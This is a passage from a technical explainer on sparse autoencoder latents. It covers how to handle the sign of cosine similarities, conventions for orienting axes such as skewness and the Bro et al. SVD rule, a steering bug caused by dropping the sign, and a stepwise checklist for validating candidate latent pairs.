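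Signed cosine identifies the near-duplicate, the antipode and the unrelated vector, but makes "cold" look weakly related. Absolute cosine finds both vectors on or near q's axis, but ranks the antipode above the near-duplicate. Centred cosine finds the contrast between "hot" and "cold", but makes the antipode look only slightly opposed to q.

"Opposite" can therefore mean the vector that would cancel q, which calls for the raw vectors, or the concept that contrasts with q, which calls for removing the shared part first. Centring makes more sense for activations and embeddings than for decoder vectors, because subtracting a mean from a decoder vector produces a vector that the SAE never adds to the reconstruction.

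Computing the encoder–decoder product requires encoder vectors as well as decoder vectors. If every latent's encoder vector equals its decoder vector, the product is the squared cosine, which is 0.86, 1, 0.08 and 0 for the four rows. The product is more informative when the two vectors differ. For example, if the antipode's encoder vector were (0, 0, 1), its product would fall from 1 to 0.

### Choosing which end is positive

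An SAE's non-negativity constraint fixes the sign of each decoder vector, but this sign doesn't indicate which end of an axis represents "more" of something. If an SAE splits distance from the start of a text into two latents, both have positive firing strengths.

Principal components, signed latents and probes trained without labels have no such constraint, so someone has to choose the sign. The most direct way is with a few labelled examples, but this works poorly if the axis barely separates the classes. If the axis classifies only 55% of examples correctly even with the correct sign, a majority vote of five examples picks that sign 59% of the time. A sign learned from one kind of text can also be wrong for another, as can happen when a truth probe is applied to negated statements.

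Other conventions use the shape of the data. Skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is, is the average cube of the values after subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It is positive when the longer tail is on the high side. Independent component analysis (ICA) does not determine the sign of each axis, so in their work on splitting cosine similarity by axis, Yamagiwa and colleagues reversed any ICA axis with negative skewness, assuming that large positive values best represent the axis's meaning. This convention comes from their earlier work on word and image embeddings.

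Another option is to choose the sign that agrees with the data. In *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007) studied this standard method, which breaks a table of data into pairs of vectors. Reversing both vectors in a pair leaves their product unchanged, so the software's choice of sign is essentially random. Two MATLAB routines returned opposite signs for the first three pairs from one small matrix. In a table of alcohol consumption, life expectancy and heart disease in ten countries, every number was positive, but every entry of the first vector was negative.

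Bro and colleagues propose that a vector v should point the same way as most of the data it represents. For data points xⱼ, they calculate

S = Σⱼ sign(v · xⱼ) (v · xⱼ)²

and reverse v if S is negative. Because of the square, this is not a simple majority vote: one point with a dot product of 3 outweighs eight points with −1. The full method calculates such a sum for each vector in the pair, one from the rows of the table and one from its columns. If they disagree, the larger one decides.

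We can compare the two conventions by applying them to four simple variables. The agreement columns give the average of sign(v · x)(v · x)² over the data points, before and after subtracting the mean. A negative number means the convention reverses the axis.

| Values along the axis | Skewness | Agreement | Agreement after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10% of cases, otherwise 0 | +2.7 | +0.10 | +0.07 |
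| 1 in 90% of cases, otherwise 0 | −2.7 | +0.90 | −0.07 |
| Bell curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| +1 or −1 in 15% of cases each, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Skewness and agreement with the data both work as sign conventions for a rare feature. For a feature present in 90% of cases, skewness reverses the axis, so that a high value means the feature is absent, which makes it risky for very dense features. Agreement with the data avoids this mistake as long as zero is meaningful, but centring removes that advantage. Bro and colleagues warn that their rule becomes arbitrary when the dot products are close to zero, and mention centred data as one cause of near-arbitrary signs.

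Neither convention works for the last variable, because its distribution is the same in both directions. *Directional Nonlinear Principal Components* (2026) states the general result that when centred data have elliptical symmetry, as multivariate normal data do, their projections onto u and −u have the same distribution. No rule based on that distribution can therefore choose between u and −u.

The skewness of a sample is almost never exactly zero, so software will return a sign even when the underlying distribution is symmetric. For 10,000 values from a bell curve, the sample skewness is typically around 0.02 in either direction, and a new sample could easily reverse the sign. It is sensible to record the size of the skewness and treat the sign as undetermined if the skewness is too close to zero.

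Skewness is more reliable for ICA axes than for principal components, because ICA looks for axes whose values don't follow a bell curve. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, found that the ICA axes of word embeddings were much further from a bell curve than the principal components. But a variable can be far from a bell curve and still have zero skewness, like the last one in the table.

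If the aim is only to compare repeated fits, a component's sign just has to be consistent across them. *Fast, Exact Bootstrap Principal Component Analysis for p>1 million* (2014) recalculates the components on many resamples of the data and flips any component whose dot product with the corresponding original component is negative. Without this step, the confidence interval for an entry can include zero even if the entry's absolute value hardly changes across resamples. The method is likely to fail when the dot product is close to zero, for example if two components have swapped places between fits.

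### Why the sign needs its own field

The absolute value of the cosine is enough to find features on the same axis, but an intervention also requires the sign. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal matched features to latents by absolute cosine, then steered by setting the matched latent to +1, assuming it pointed the same way as the feature. In a small test model, the matched latent pointed the opposite way, with a weight of −0.82.

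Ignoring the other terms, setting that latent to +1 makes the feature's output −0.82 before the final ReLU. The ReLU turns this into 0, the same as without steering, so the measured effect was exactly 0. Setting the latent to −1 gives +0.82, which passes through the ReLU and raises the output.

The error was easy to misread because the output stayed at zero, which looked like a valid finding that the latent had no effect on the feature. If the output could have gone negative, steering would have lowered it and revealed the wrong sign. Bal's later finding that some latents can steer a feature they never fire for depended on correcting this error.

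In the repaired code, each match has one field for the unsigned cosine, from 0 to 1, and another for the sign, +1 or −1. The steering function takes the sign as a required argument. Bal also added a permanent test that steers an opposed latent and checks that the effect is exactly 0 with the wrong sign and positive with the right one.

Storing the cosine's size and sign in separate fields lets code rank matches by size without losing the sign. A single signed cosine contains the same information, but code may take its absolute value for ranking and then pass on only that number. When Wieciech and colleagues tested signed latents on toy data, they likewise first selected latents with a high absolute cosine to a known axis u, then multiplied each latent's firing strength by the sign of dᵢ · u. If a latent points against u and has a firing strength of −3, its corrected value is +3.

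The sign field also makes it possible to spot some failures without running the model. Bal let several features match the same latent. In all five failures caused by antipodal pairs, the list of matches showed one latent matched to two features with opposite signs. For a non-negative latent, a sign of −1 alone means it probably won't detect the feature.

With each ablation result, Bal also stores the share of examples on which the latent fires. An ablation effect of zero can mean that the latent has little influence, and so isn't useful for this feature, or that it was never active, in which case the researcher should look for another latent that does fire.

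### Checking a candidate pair

These steps start with the test that takes the least compute. The first two need only the SAE's weights, the third needs some text, and the last needs repeated runs of the model.

1. **Search both ends.** List the latents with the highest and the lowest signed cosines to the query, and store the size and sign of each. This is reasoned advice, based on the arithmetic of signed rankings and not on an experiment.

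2. **Compare encoders and decoders.** Calculate both cosines and keep both signs. Two values near −1 suggest that the latents cover opposite halves of one axis, and two near +1 suggest a duplicate. This step has experimental support from Sun and colleagues' work on small models, mostly for dense latents. The choice of a threshold, such as 0.9, is a matter of judgement.

3. **Check firing on examples of each side.** Run the encoder on text that contains the first feature, text that contains the second, and text that contains neither. Each latent should fire on its own side and stay silent on the other two. Experiments on toy models support this step: it would have caught all five of Bal's antipodal failures before any intervention. Examples without either feature are needed because a latent that fires on almost everything would otherwise pass.

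The examples should also vary in wording. When Bal expanded the GPT-2 test with prompts that used the same eight sentences for different countries, more concepts shared a closest latent and fewer had a good match. Borderline results also need care, because small software differences can change them. One latent in the poorer toy SAE, with a cosine of 0.924, counted as silent or not depending on which build of the same software ran the test.

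4. **Intervene in the direction of use.** For a monitor, remove the latent's contribution when the feature is present. For steering, push along the latent with the correct sign when the feature is absent. To find out whether two latents can act as a single control, push along each and compare the effects. Experiments support this step as well, since Wieciech and colleagues found that near-antipodal pairs often failed to produce opposite effects.

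High cosines are a poor substitute for this test when the SAE is weak. Among latents that fired, the correlation between cosine and the logarithm of ablation specificity was 0.86 in Bal's better toy SAE but only 0.47 in the poorer one. Effects may also be much less specific in a real model. In the GPT-2 SAE, the median specificity was 1.6 for ablation and 2.2 for steering, where 1 means the target changed no more than the other outputs did on average. In the better toy SAE, the medians were 134 and 38. The GPT-2 figures come from only seven latents, which is too few to estimate what to expect, but they are a reason to test each latent.
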